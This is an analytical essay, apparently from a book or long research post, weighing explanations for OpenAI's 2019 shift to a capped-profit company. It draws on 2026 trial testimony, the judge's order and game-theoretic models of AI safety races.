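Microsoft's fear of Google was mostly commercial. Scott was looking at search and email, where the two companies competed for users and advertising. OpenAI had begun racing Google because its founders feared that Google would control AGI. When OpenAI took its largest investment from Microsoft in 2019, the two motives became hard to separate.

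Microsoft also gained more power than OpenAI's public description of the structure suggested. It had no seat on the board, but according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, it gained approval rights over "Major Decisions", including distributions to partners, changes to the company's structure, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. If its share was $1 billion, everyone else had put in about $176 million. That is much less than the $500 million Altman had mentioned to Scott, so the first round either fell short or included money investors had promised but not yet paid.

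In the March announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. Four months later, one investor, Microsoft, could apparently veto a merger. OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped the other project without merging, and the investors had all agreed that the Charter came first. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company had never refused a request for approval. But nobody has tested what would happen if OpenAI tried to stop competing while its main investor was funding it to compete.

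OpenAI's attitude to revenue changed quickly too. In March it hoped to work out how to earn a return "only once we've created safe AGI". In July OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would license some of its earlier technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. It said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but would change its focus. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Less than two years later, while negotiating Microsoft's next investment, Altman wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

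### The end of the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap. It completed the change on 28 October 2025, when the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. All its owners now hold ordinary stock, with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% and Microsoft about 27%, while the other 47% went to other investors and to current and former employees. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which will pay out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argued that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". That is an advantage over waiting for investors to reach their caps, but the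 Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above them, which would have been worth far more in the future OpenAI had described in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted restrictions on raising capital. Earlier that year, OpenAI had argued that the cap made sense when one laboratory seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

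## Sworn testimony and later accounts

When the trial opened in April 2026, the two sides gave the jury different reasons for the capped-profit company. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the company critical to buying computing power and paying top scientists to stay competitive with DeepMind. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the defendants had been greedy. Savitt's explanation combined the cost of compute and the rivalry with Google, so the jurors did not need to ask which mattered more.

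The witnesses had to recall events from seven to eleven years earlier, and most of them stood to gain or lose a great deal. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the October 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him, but he owned a competitor, xAI, which would have benefited if he had won.

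Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyers told the judge about a text message Musk had allegedly sent Brockman a few days before the trial. Brockman had suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk allegedly answered that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The jury never heard this, because the judge thought OpenAI should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

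### Google's part in the founding

Musk testified that when OpenAI began, Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI, with nothing to counterbalance it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Judging by his emails from 2015 and 2016, he almost certainly believed this at the time. He also repeated his claim that OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a speciesist. Courthouse News described his delivery as monotone except when he recounted his conversations with Page. He seems to have held a real grudge against Page, but that doesn't show that Page's remark led to OpenAI's founding.

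Musk exaggerated his part in the founding. According to The Decoder, he told the court that he had come up with the idea, recruited the key people and provided "all of the initial funding". But the earliest known proposal is Altman's email of May 2015, and Musk's planned share of the first budget was $60 million of about $105 million.

Musk and Brockman also disagreed about who recruited Sutskever. Musk said that he had. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, and that Sutskever gave him the final yes in a text message just before the launch. The emails fit Brockman's account a little better. On the morning of the launch, Musk was still asking Altman whether Sutskever had given a firm answer, which Musk would probably have known if he had just persuaded him. But Sutskever may have needed to hear from several people before he agreed.

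Altman testified that he nearly didn't start OpenAI, because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead, according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He sounded much more confident in his emails to Musk in the summer of 2015, but he was asking Musk to back a competitor to Google, so he had good reason to keep any doubts to himself.

His memory of being an underdog also helped him in court, since a laboratory that starts hopelessly behind a giant has an innocent reason to need a lot of money. The same story helped Musk, because the more threatening Google had been, the more public-spirited his donations looked. The two enemies agreed under oath that OpenAI began as an answer to Google, but because both benefited from saying so, their testimony is weaker evidence than it might seem. What they wrote in 2015 is better evidence.

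Altman's second stated reason for founding OpenAI was that no one person should be in charge of AGI. This fits the emails about Google and the September 2017 letter in which Brockman and Sutskever applied the same principle to Musk. It fits less well with Altman's first plan, which left the hardest decisions to five people he had picked.

In testimony about Musk's departure from OpenAI in 2018, Brockman said Musk told him he would start an AGI competitor inside Tesla and that there was "no hope" for OpenAI, a "zero percent chance" (Lopatto, 2026). Brockman said Musk cared most about having a counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

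This account helped Brockman, because Musk is less sympathetic as a donor who left thinking OpenAI would fail than as one whose partners betrayed him. Musk's 2018 emails support it, though the one in which he put OpenAI's chance at 0% dates from December of that year. Brockman may have misremembered the figure as coming ten months earlier, or Musk may have said it twice.

### Why the nonprofit could not go on

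Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. In The Mendocino Voice's account of his reasoning, Altman said Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million after failing to get his way, leaving OpenAI with enough money to pay its bills for only a very short time. He and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but OpenAI needed hundreds of millions, and later billions.

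Musk agreed in his pretrial deposition that the quarterly payments had stopped, but gave a different reason. According to the judge's order of January 2026, reproduced by FindLaw, he said that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". He had come to think that Altman and Brockman's real goal was a "closed-source maximum-profit entity".

The emails of 20 September 2017 support both men's accounts. Musk wrote that he was withholding money because he did not want to fund somebody else's start-up. But he wrote this within ten minutes of receiving Brockman and Sutskever's letter refusing to give him control, so Altman could reasonably conclude that the refusal had provoked him.

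On the stand, Musk said he had been "a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup", nearly the same words he had used in that email. The testimony was risky because his case depended on his having discovered the wrong much later than the email.

Musk's $20 million a year would have covered about two-fifths of what OpenAI spent in 2018. Losing it explains why money was short that winter, but not why OpenAI wanted billions, because no one had expected his quarterly gifts to provide that much.

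Altman's figure of $50 million is hard to reconcile with the charity's tax returns, which show about $138 million in contributions by the end of 2023, about $100 million of it from donors other than Musk. Altman may have meant a single year, since the charity received $49.9 million in 2018. Or he may have meant only the gifts that he and Brockman had personally requested.

Brockman testified at the trial that donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million in all, according to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Altman testified that Musk had provided 28% of its funding, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Musk's $38 million is 27.5% of $138 million, which is consistent with both statements.

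The documents give less support to Altman's claim that there was no other way. Zilis wrote in September 2017 that two of the founders, Brockman and Sutskever, thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations with a determined effort, though Altman was already doubtful. Zilis also testified at the trial, but she worked for Musk and has four children with him, so her notes from the time are safer evidence than her memory. Altman was very probably right that donations could not have covered the billions OpenAI went on to spend.

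Altman said the money OpenAI raised after Musk's departure kept it going but fell far short of what it wanted. This supports interpreting the 2019 figures to mean that the first round of share sales raised about $176 million, not the $500 million he had hoped for.

Sutskever tied the creation of a company to compute more closely than any other witness did. He said a machine on the scale of a human brain would take "a lot of dollars", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He said that asking for donations had met with some "reasonable success", but that the consensus was to form a company. When the judge asked what more computing had done for OpenAI, Sutskever compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat, and added that without funding there is no big computer.

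He owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and a victory for Musk could have greatly reduced its value. Musk's lawyers therefore asked the judge to let them treat him as a hostile witness. She refused, but gave both sides more freedom in questioning him. But he had also left to found a competing laboratory, was estranged from Altman and Brockman, and had just described spending months collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty. If he had wanted only to protect his shares, he would probably have criticized Altman less harshly.

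The documents confirm most of what he said about money. Donors gave nearly all that the founders had budgeted for the first three years, and in a July 2017 memo he argued for a much bigger computer. In the memo he compared OpenAI's hardware with Google's, but in court he compared it with a brain, which is a reason for more hardware that doesn't depend on Google. He probably had both reasons in mind in 2017, though the reported testimony includes only the comparison with a brain.

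"Consensus" is also slightly too strong. Altman told Musk in September 2017 that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Sutskever himself still found it acceptable that November. The founders seem to have agreed on a company only in 2018, after Musk had left.

Nadella explained the change from Microsoft's point of view. He said the company had first helped OpenAI with discounted cloud computing but could not afford to continue "once the bill started going up". An investment that might earn a return was easier to accept. Microsoft was a defendant and owned about 27% of OpenAI, so Nadella had a strong incentive to present the investment as an ordinary business decision. But the documents support his account, since Microsoft had refused OpenAI cheap computing for Dota in August 2017 because of the cost.

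The cloud bill explains why Microsoft stopped subsidising a charity, but Kevin Scott's worried 2019 email about Google's lead is the better source for why it wanted to be involved with OpenAI at all. Musk told the jury that Microsoft got involved because of him, and that nobody else could have got Nadella to answer the phone, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. His name surely helped, but Nadella had sent OpenAI's launch statement to his executives the day after it appeared, and it was Altman who sent Musk the terms of the 2016 deal.

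Musk objected to the size of OpenAI's for-profit company, testifying that a for-profit could help the nonprofit but could not far exceed it, Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) reported. The position is coherent and many of OpenAI's critics share it, but it is hard to find in what Musk wrote in 2017. Savitt called the two versions "a tale of two Elons". In 2017 Musk was asking for more than half of the new company, and a few months later he wanted to put OpenAI inside Tesla, where the nonprofit would have been very small by comparison.

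Altman said that in those talks Musk promised to give up control over time but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman had watched many start-ups at Y Combinator and knew that founders rarely give up power over a successful company. Musk wrote in an email of 13 September 2017 that his initial control would "change quickly", which confirms the promise, but nothing in the email would have forced him to keep it.

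Altman also repeated under oath OpenAI's story that Musk had talked of passing control to his children. It still comes only from Musk's opponents.

### Brockman's thirty billion dollars

Molo first questioned Brockman about his wealth. Brockman agreed that he owned close to $30 billion of OpenAI and had paid nothing for it. Molo then turned to the journal entry in which Brockman had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman said he meant that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman admitted he had not.

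Brockman was probably being honest when he said he wanted to be rich, because he gained nothing by saying so. The size of his fortune is weaker evidence than Molo implied, because nobody in 2017 could have known that OpenAI would be worth $852 billion.

The court papers leave the date of Brockman's entry unclear. The judge's order places it in September 2017, but in coverage of the testimony, Local News Matters says August and Sherwood News gives 21 August 2018. The year must be wrong, because Brockman was wondering in the entry whether to give Musk control, and Musk had already left by August 2018. If the day is right, Brockman wrote the entry a week before Zilis sent Musk her notes, and a month before he and Sutskever offered to give up equity to keep Musk from becoming a dictator. That order would reflect better on Brockman, because he would have thought about the money first and then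 been willing to risk it.

Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had proposed 11% each, with a bare majority for Musk. At 11%, Brockman's stake would have reached $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, roughly half the valuation that Zilis's notes imply. He now holds about 3.5% of OpenAI, a third of the share he had asked for, but the company is worth far more than he had imagined.

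Brockman also told the court that the nonprofit mission had given OpenAI a "moral high ground" over competitors such as DeepMind, which matches his January 2018 email to Musk. Molo asked him several times how he reconciled that with his shares. Brockman answered that the nonprofit now owned a stake worth as much as $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. This is a fair answer to the charge that he harmed the charity, but it doesn't address what he wanted in 2017.

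### The judge's order of January 2026

Three months before any of this testimony, Gonzalez Rogers had sorted through the papers to decide whether there was anything for a jury to hear. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for judgment without a trial. To give it, she would have had to find that no reasonable jury could side with Musk, even reading every document in the way that favoured him most. Her order is therefore a list of things a jury could have believed. The main ones, with the papers she relied on, were these:

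| What a jury could have found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Musk gave his money on two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and stay a nonprofit | Musk's deposition |
| Altman and Brockman misled him about keeping the nonprofit | Their assurances of September 2017, Brockman's notes of that November, and his email of January 2018 |
| Musk believed them | Musk's deposition, and his payments until September 2020 |
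| Musk could not have discovered the truth before August 2021 | His deposition, Altman's message that investors should "never expect a profit", and OpenAI's deposition on the profit cap |
| Microsoft knew that it was helping with a breach | Kevin Scott's email of March 2018, notes of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020, and a 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit from formal control |

She also found some contrary evidence. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the capped-profit company on 31 August 2018, more than six months before the announcement, and Musk did not reply.

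Neither side in these disputes denied that OpenAI had feared Google. In the part of the order that sets out undisputed facts, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the founders had concluded, after months of discussion, that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, and that by 2017 they were increasingly worried that AGI would need more capital than donors would provide. The two sides could still argue about what these facts meant.

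The order is less reliable on who said what, and when. Altman used the phrase about Google in his first email to Musk, at the start of the months of discussion rather than as a result of them. Gonzalez Rogers also described Musk as proposing in 2017 that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but Karpathy wrote those words at the end of January 2018, and Musk passed them on with his approval.

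Her most valuable additions concern money. An OpenAI representative had testified before the trial that the capped-profit company's total cap was "north of $250 billion", and that the nonprofit would get its share of the returns only after that. Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion was capped at $20 billion. Even if first-round investors had put in $500 million, a cap of 100 times their investment would have come to $50 billion. The remaining $180 billion or more presumably belonged to employees or future investors. Musk called the cap illusory, which is too strong for a company whose leaders expected to build AGI. But Altman had not told him the figure, and few readers of the 2019 announcement would have guessed it.

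Microsoft's limits were proportionally lower on its later investments. It could receive up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021 and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023, with the second limit rising by 20% a year from January 2025.

The order also describes a plan that doesn't fit either side's story very well. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI meant to launch a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Under this plan, OpenAI would sell compute as well as having to buy it. A year later OpenAI announced that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI, although it had evidently thought about revenue before then.

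### Stuart Russell on the race

Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's founders had promised a public-spirited counterweight to DeepMind. They called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to explain why the world might need one. He was their only expert witness on the technology, and SecurityWeek reported that his fee was $5,000 an hour.

On 30 April, before Russell testified, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that he could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She had also warned them not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC News reported. Russell could still discuss unemployment, disinformation, discrimination, cyberattacks and emotional attachment to chatbots. He could also discuss AI races, but not how he feared they might end.

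His account of racing, given on 4 May, went roughly like this:

1. Whoever develops AGI first will have a very big advantage, and the lead will keep growing.
2. A handful of early companies could therefore come to control most of the world's economic activity.
3. So much money is at stake that safety may become "a secondary consideration".
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and until somebody does, each company "feels that it needs to be in this race".

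The first three steps describe a race for profit, but the last is closer to mutual fear. Russell did not distinguish between the two motives, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to ask him to, because they were arguing that profit had corrupted OpenAI.

Russell's argument fits the companies of 2026 better than it fits the charity OpenAI was in 2015. OpenAI's founders did expect the first AGI to give its owner an enormous advantage, but they wrote more about power than about markets, and they had no shareholders to enrich. If the last step of Russell's argument is right, OpenAI would have felt the same pressure to race whether or not it stayed a nonprofit. That would have been awkward for Musk, who was asking the court to make OpenAI a nonprofit again.

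On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Russell whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI. Russell said he didn't know what Tesla was doing, but that if it was, "then, yes". Musk had told the jury the previous week that he expected AGI as soon as the following year, which made the question harder for him to dismiss as far-fetched.

Russell had no first-hand knowledge of the founding and did not claim any. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* observed that his testimony gave jurors a way to think about competition over AGI, but that it did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific commitment.

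In a rare account from the other side of the rivalry, Russell said that somebody at Google DeepMind had told him they were in a race that they "couldn't pull out of", according to PC Gamer. The laboratory has been called Google DeepMind only since 2023, so the conversation may well have taken place after ChatGPT had alarmed Google. The remark is also second-hand, which makes it poor evidence of how Hassabis and his colleagues felt in 2015. But the speaker, who worked for a laboratory that Musk had accused of wanting one mind to rule the world, apparently felt trapped in the race, as OpenAI's founders did.

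## Compute costs, racing or private gain: testing the explanations

### How a race can start without profit

If Russell's acquaintance at Google DeepMind was right, people can dislike a race and still feel unable to leave it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written two years before OpenAI existed, explains how this could happen to teams with no special interest in money.

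In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so a weak team can beat a strong one by being more careless. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams value the possible outcomes like this:

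| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds a working AI | 1 |
| A rival builds a working AI | 1 − e |
| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

The number e measures the teams' enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and both know it. A wants to be as safe as it can without tempting B to overtake it. To draw level, B would have to be 0.2 less safe than A. So if A chooses safety s, B can expect s − 0.2 from winning and s × (1 − e) from letting A win. B will leave A alone as long as winning is worth no more to it than losing, which means that A's safety can be at most 0.2 ÷ e. (In general, it is the leader's advantage divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.)

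With a low enmity of 0.25, A can choose a safety level of 0.8. B would have to cut its safety level to 0.6 to catch up, which would be worth 0.6 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.8 × 0.75, also 0.6, so B gains nothing by catching up. The risk of disaster is 20%.

With an enmity of 1, B gets nothing if A wins. If A still chose 0.8, B would choose just below 0.6 and win. A is secure only at 0.2, where B could not get ahead even by dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster is now 80%, although the teams are as capable as before.

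Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount gains a slightly better chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when s = µ ÷ (e × n), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The table compares the average risk of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

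| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams that are nearly level find out that they are. Having more teams also increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row becomes 80%.

None of this depends on why a team wants to win. A company that cared only about its own profits would get nothing from a rival's success, so its enmity would be 1. A charity would have an enmity near 0 if it trusted its rival, but it would race as hard as the company if it expected the rival to set up a dictatorship. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with firms in place of teams and gives enmity the same role. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's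 fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, which suggests an enmity much closer to 1 than to 0.

Fear could produce a worse race than greed. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of their analysis. Someone who expects a rival's victory to bring a permanent dictatorship might feel that way, but a company that only wants money has no reason to, since its shareholders would survive a competitor's success.

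The pursuit of profit can also start a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. At moderate levels of danger, the firms may end up either racing or going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A race is therefore poor evidence of its participants' motives, and we need other evidence to judge OpenAI's.

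### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues took the number of teams as given, whereas OpenAI's founders were deciding whether to add one. In this model, a team without rivals has no reason to take risks, so B's entry would raise the risk from zero to 20% at low enmity and 80% at high enmity. B might still be right to enter if A would ignore safety anyway or misuse a working AI, which is roughly what Musk believed about DeepMind.

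The model also leaves out funding. Each team's capability is fixed, but OpenAI in 2019 was trying to buy more. Suppose B could raise enough money to go from 0.5 to 0.7. B could do this without dropping any precautions, but A's lead would disappear, and two equal teams with any enmity would undercut each other until neither took precautions. The danger in the model is greatest when the follower catches up. Real laboratories cannot measure each other so exactly, so the effect would be less extreme, but a laboratory that joins a race to make it safer could still make it more dangerous.

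Mistaken beliefs matter for the same reason. If A wrongly thought B had a capability of 0.65, it would act as if its lead were only 0.05. Even at the low enmity of 0.25, A would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.2, raising the risk from 20% to 80%. Musk's advice to overestimate competitors is therefore dangerous in this model.

### What makes cooperation possible

In July 2019, the month Microsoft committed its $1 billion, three OpenAI employees published a paper about avoiding such races. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described companies that would all prefer to be careful but might each cut corners because they expected the others to. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), warned that competitive pressure could make companies "under-invest in safety".

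For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and it can do that while still competing on research. They identified five things that make cooperation more attractive:

1. Each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
2. Both gain more if both cooperate.
3. A company loses less if it cooperates and the other does not.
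4. A company gains less by taking advantage of the other's cooperation.
5. Both lose more if neither cooperates.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company gets 4 if both it and its rival are careful, 2 if both are careless, 3 if only the rival is careful, and 0 if only the company is careful. If the company puts the probability that its rival will be careful at p, it expects 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from being careless. Being careful is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds.

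Suppose the company fears what its rival would do if it won, so that being careful alone is worth −2. It would then need to be more than 80% sure that its rival would be careful too. If some safeguard raised that value to 1, 50% would be enough. Enmity therefore makes a company need more trust in its rival when it is least inclined to trust. Askell and colleagues made this connection, and cited the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful project as a way to reduce the pressure.

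Even when caution is worthwhile, a developer may choose it only if it expects its rival to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Both choose to be unsafe if an unsafe developer's chance of losing everything is below about 51%, and both choose to be safe if it is above about 92%. Between those levels, each does best by copying the other, so the same risk could lead both to be safe or both to be unsafe.

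Askell and colleagues were too optimistic about motives. They treated companies as caring only about profit because they thought this was the worst case. They wrote that other motives would generally favour responsible development and "rarely push against it". But at OpenAI, their own employer, fear of DeepMind had created pressure to move fast for more than three years before there was an investor. They came close to seeing this in a footnote, where they imagined a company releasing an AI that it considered worse than nothing because it thought a rival's would be worse.

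### Five explanations of the 2019 change

The model shows that OpenAI could have raced without a profit motive. It does not show why OpenAI needed a company to do it. The five usual explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | When the change should come | What terms to expect | What reasons to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute costs | When the bill outgrows donations | Very large sums, or computing itself | The price of experiments |
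| Keeping up with Google | When matching Google becomes too expensive for a charity | Enough money to match Google, whoever ends up in charge | Google's lead |
| Competition for staff | When people leave or refuse jobs over pay | Shares for employees | Pay at other laboratories |
| Loss of Musk's money | Soon after he stops paying | About $20 million a year from somebody else | A gap in the budget |
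| Founders' wealth or control | As soon as OpenAI is worth owning | Large stakes for the founders, or votes that keep them in charge | Public-spirited ones, with franker remarks in private |

Compute costs fit the timing of the 2019 restructuring well. OpenAI's cloud bill almost quadrupled in 2018, and its net assets at the end of that year equalled about two weeks' spending. The sums involved also fit, as does the Microsoft deal, which brought both money and a supplier of computing. OpenAI gave this reason in 2019, and Sutskever repeated it under oath.

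But the founders began planning a company in the summer of 2017, when they were still spending twice as much on staff as on cloud computing. That November, Brockman wrote that more money would not make them move faster at the time. It was sensible to prepare for the costs they expected later, but the size of those costs depended on what they intended to build. Compute costs also don't explain why employees should receive shares.

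The wish to keep up with Google better explains the amount of money, since Musk and Karpathy both started from what Google could spend, and the March 2019 draft cited growing investment by the rest of the field. It doesn't explain the timing by itself, because the founders had feared Google since 2015 and had managed as a charity for three years. The new factor was the rising cost of keeping up.

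The founders also had limits on what they would do to catch Google, since they turned down both Musk's terms in 2017 and his proposal to join Tesla.

Competition for staff explains almost perfectly why OpenAI offered employees shares, but not why it sought billions of dollars. OpenAI spent $15.4 million on staff in 2018, so it could have doubled everyone's pay for less than the $20 million a year that Musk had once agreed to give. The accounts may understate the problem because they leave out people who turned OpenAI down, but paying a hundred researchers still would not require billions.

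Altman has put more weight on the loss of Musk's money. That loss left OpenAI short of cash, but the founders were discussing a company two months before Musk threatened to stop paying, and his gifts were tiny compared with the sums they had in mind. His departure may have mattered more, because he had stood in the way of both an ordinary company and the token sale.

The evidence that the founders wanted wealth differs by founder. Brockman admitted under oath that he did, and he received a stake now worth close to $30 billion. Altman, who designed the structure, told Musk in 2022 that he had never held any equity in OpenAI. He therefore fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that the founders converted a charity to get rich. He may still have had selfish motives, since running the leading AI laboratory brings power and fame. The founders also capped returns when they could have formed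 an ordinary company, although the cap still allowed enormous fortunes.

The desire for control is a better explanation, because it accounts for why the founders said no to Musk twice and why they liked an investment that left their own board in charge. It does not explain why they needed the money. And if Altman mainly wanted to secure his own position, he made a mistake, because the board was still able to dismiss him in November 2023.

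### Did compute leave OpenAI any choice?

Compute costs explain when the change came, and Google explains why the founders thought they needed so much compute. That suggests the two were never really alternatives. The argument goes like this:

1. By 2019 the computing needed for the most capable AI systems cost more than any charity was likely to raise.
2. OpenAI needed that much computing only because it meant to build such systems.
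3. It meant to build them largely because it did not want Google to be alone at the frontier.
4. So the cost of compute forced OpenAI to change only because OpenAI had already decided to race.

The third step is the least certain, since researchers also want to build the best systems for their own sake. The second is easier to check. OpenAI's estimate of the trend in compute, with prices halving every two years, implied a cloud bill of about $525 million for 2019. A laboratory one year behind that trend would have paid around $45 million. Donations could have given OpenAI a little under $30 million for computing, so it would have been short even a year behind the trend, but by an amount a few generous people might have covered.

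This makes the argument look stronger than it is. To stay one year behind in 2020, the same laboratory would have had to pay about $370 million. Staying a fixed time behind only delays the expense. Unless its donations grew as fast as the cost of computing, a charity would have had to fall further behind every year. OpenAI's trend was too steep, so the charity would have fallen behind more slowly than the trend implies, but it would still have fallen behind. The cost of compute was therefore a serious threat to anyone who wanted to stay close to Google, even if they didn't want to beat it.

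Askell and colleagues noted that AI might turn out to be a race without a finish line, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another. If so, one large gift would not have solved OpenAI's problem.

OpenAI answers the charge that it chose to race with the argument in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to be effective. If safety work and influence both require the best systems, a desire to win isn't needed to explain why OpenAI pursued them.

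The case for this is reasonable. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems, and researchers cannot study a system that does not exist or that its owner will not share. OpenAI could experiment with holding back GPT-2 only because it had built the model. Its results also won it attention, and Kevin Scott took the company much more seriously once it was training large language models.

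However, much of the early work on safety did not need a frontier system. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. Outside groups could study the misuse of GPT-2 without building it because OpenAI gave them access. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did their work on AI races with pencil and paper. OpenAI's largest computing jobs in 2018 trained AI to play the video game Dota. OpenAI learned a lot from them about training at scale, but they can hardly be called safety research.

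A different weakness of the claim about influence is that any laboratory can make it. If every laboratory that cares about safety has to match the leader, none of them can ever slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. One of its reasons is that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. OpenAI would have had to weigh this effect against any influence it gained, but the published documents do not show anyone trying to do so.

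Sutskever gave a more candid version of the argument in July 2017, when he told Musk that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". To do that, OpenAI would have to be the first to build AGI, or close to it, and studying other people's systems would not be enough. Racing therefore remains part of the explanation, with safety as a public-spirited reason for it.

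### Two other laboratories

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded, and it has remained a nonprofit. It did not set out to be the first to build AGI, and spent its early years on projects such as Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. More recently it has released language models called OLMo, along with their training data and code, so that other researchers can study how they work.

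The institute shows that an AI laboratory could survive these years as a charity and do useful research. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have done, because it had a very rich founder behind it from the start and did not face OpenAI's problem, since it never tried to match Google. Someone who thinks the builders of the first AGI will determine the future would probably not consider the institute a success on OpenAI's terms, however good its papers are.

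DeepMind is the more useful comparison because it wanted to build AGI and had already faced the cost of trying. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book, Peter Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, partly because it had become too expensive. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising.

After selling DeepMind, Hassabis worked for several years to separate it from Google, or at least to let it run independently. Ten people told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to protect it from corporate interference. Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a separate company, according to Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Their lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years.

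The founders apparently suggested a nonprofit-like legal structure because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. According to a news report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. Google had a point, since DeepMind lost £470 million (about $630 million) in 2018, and at that rate Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about nineteen months.

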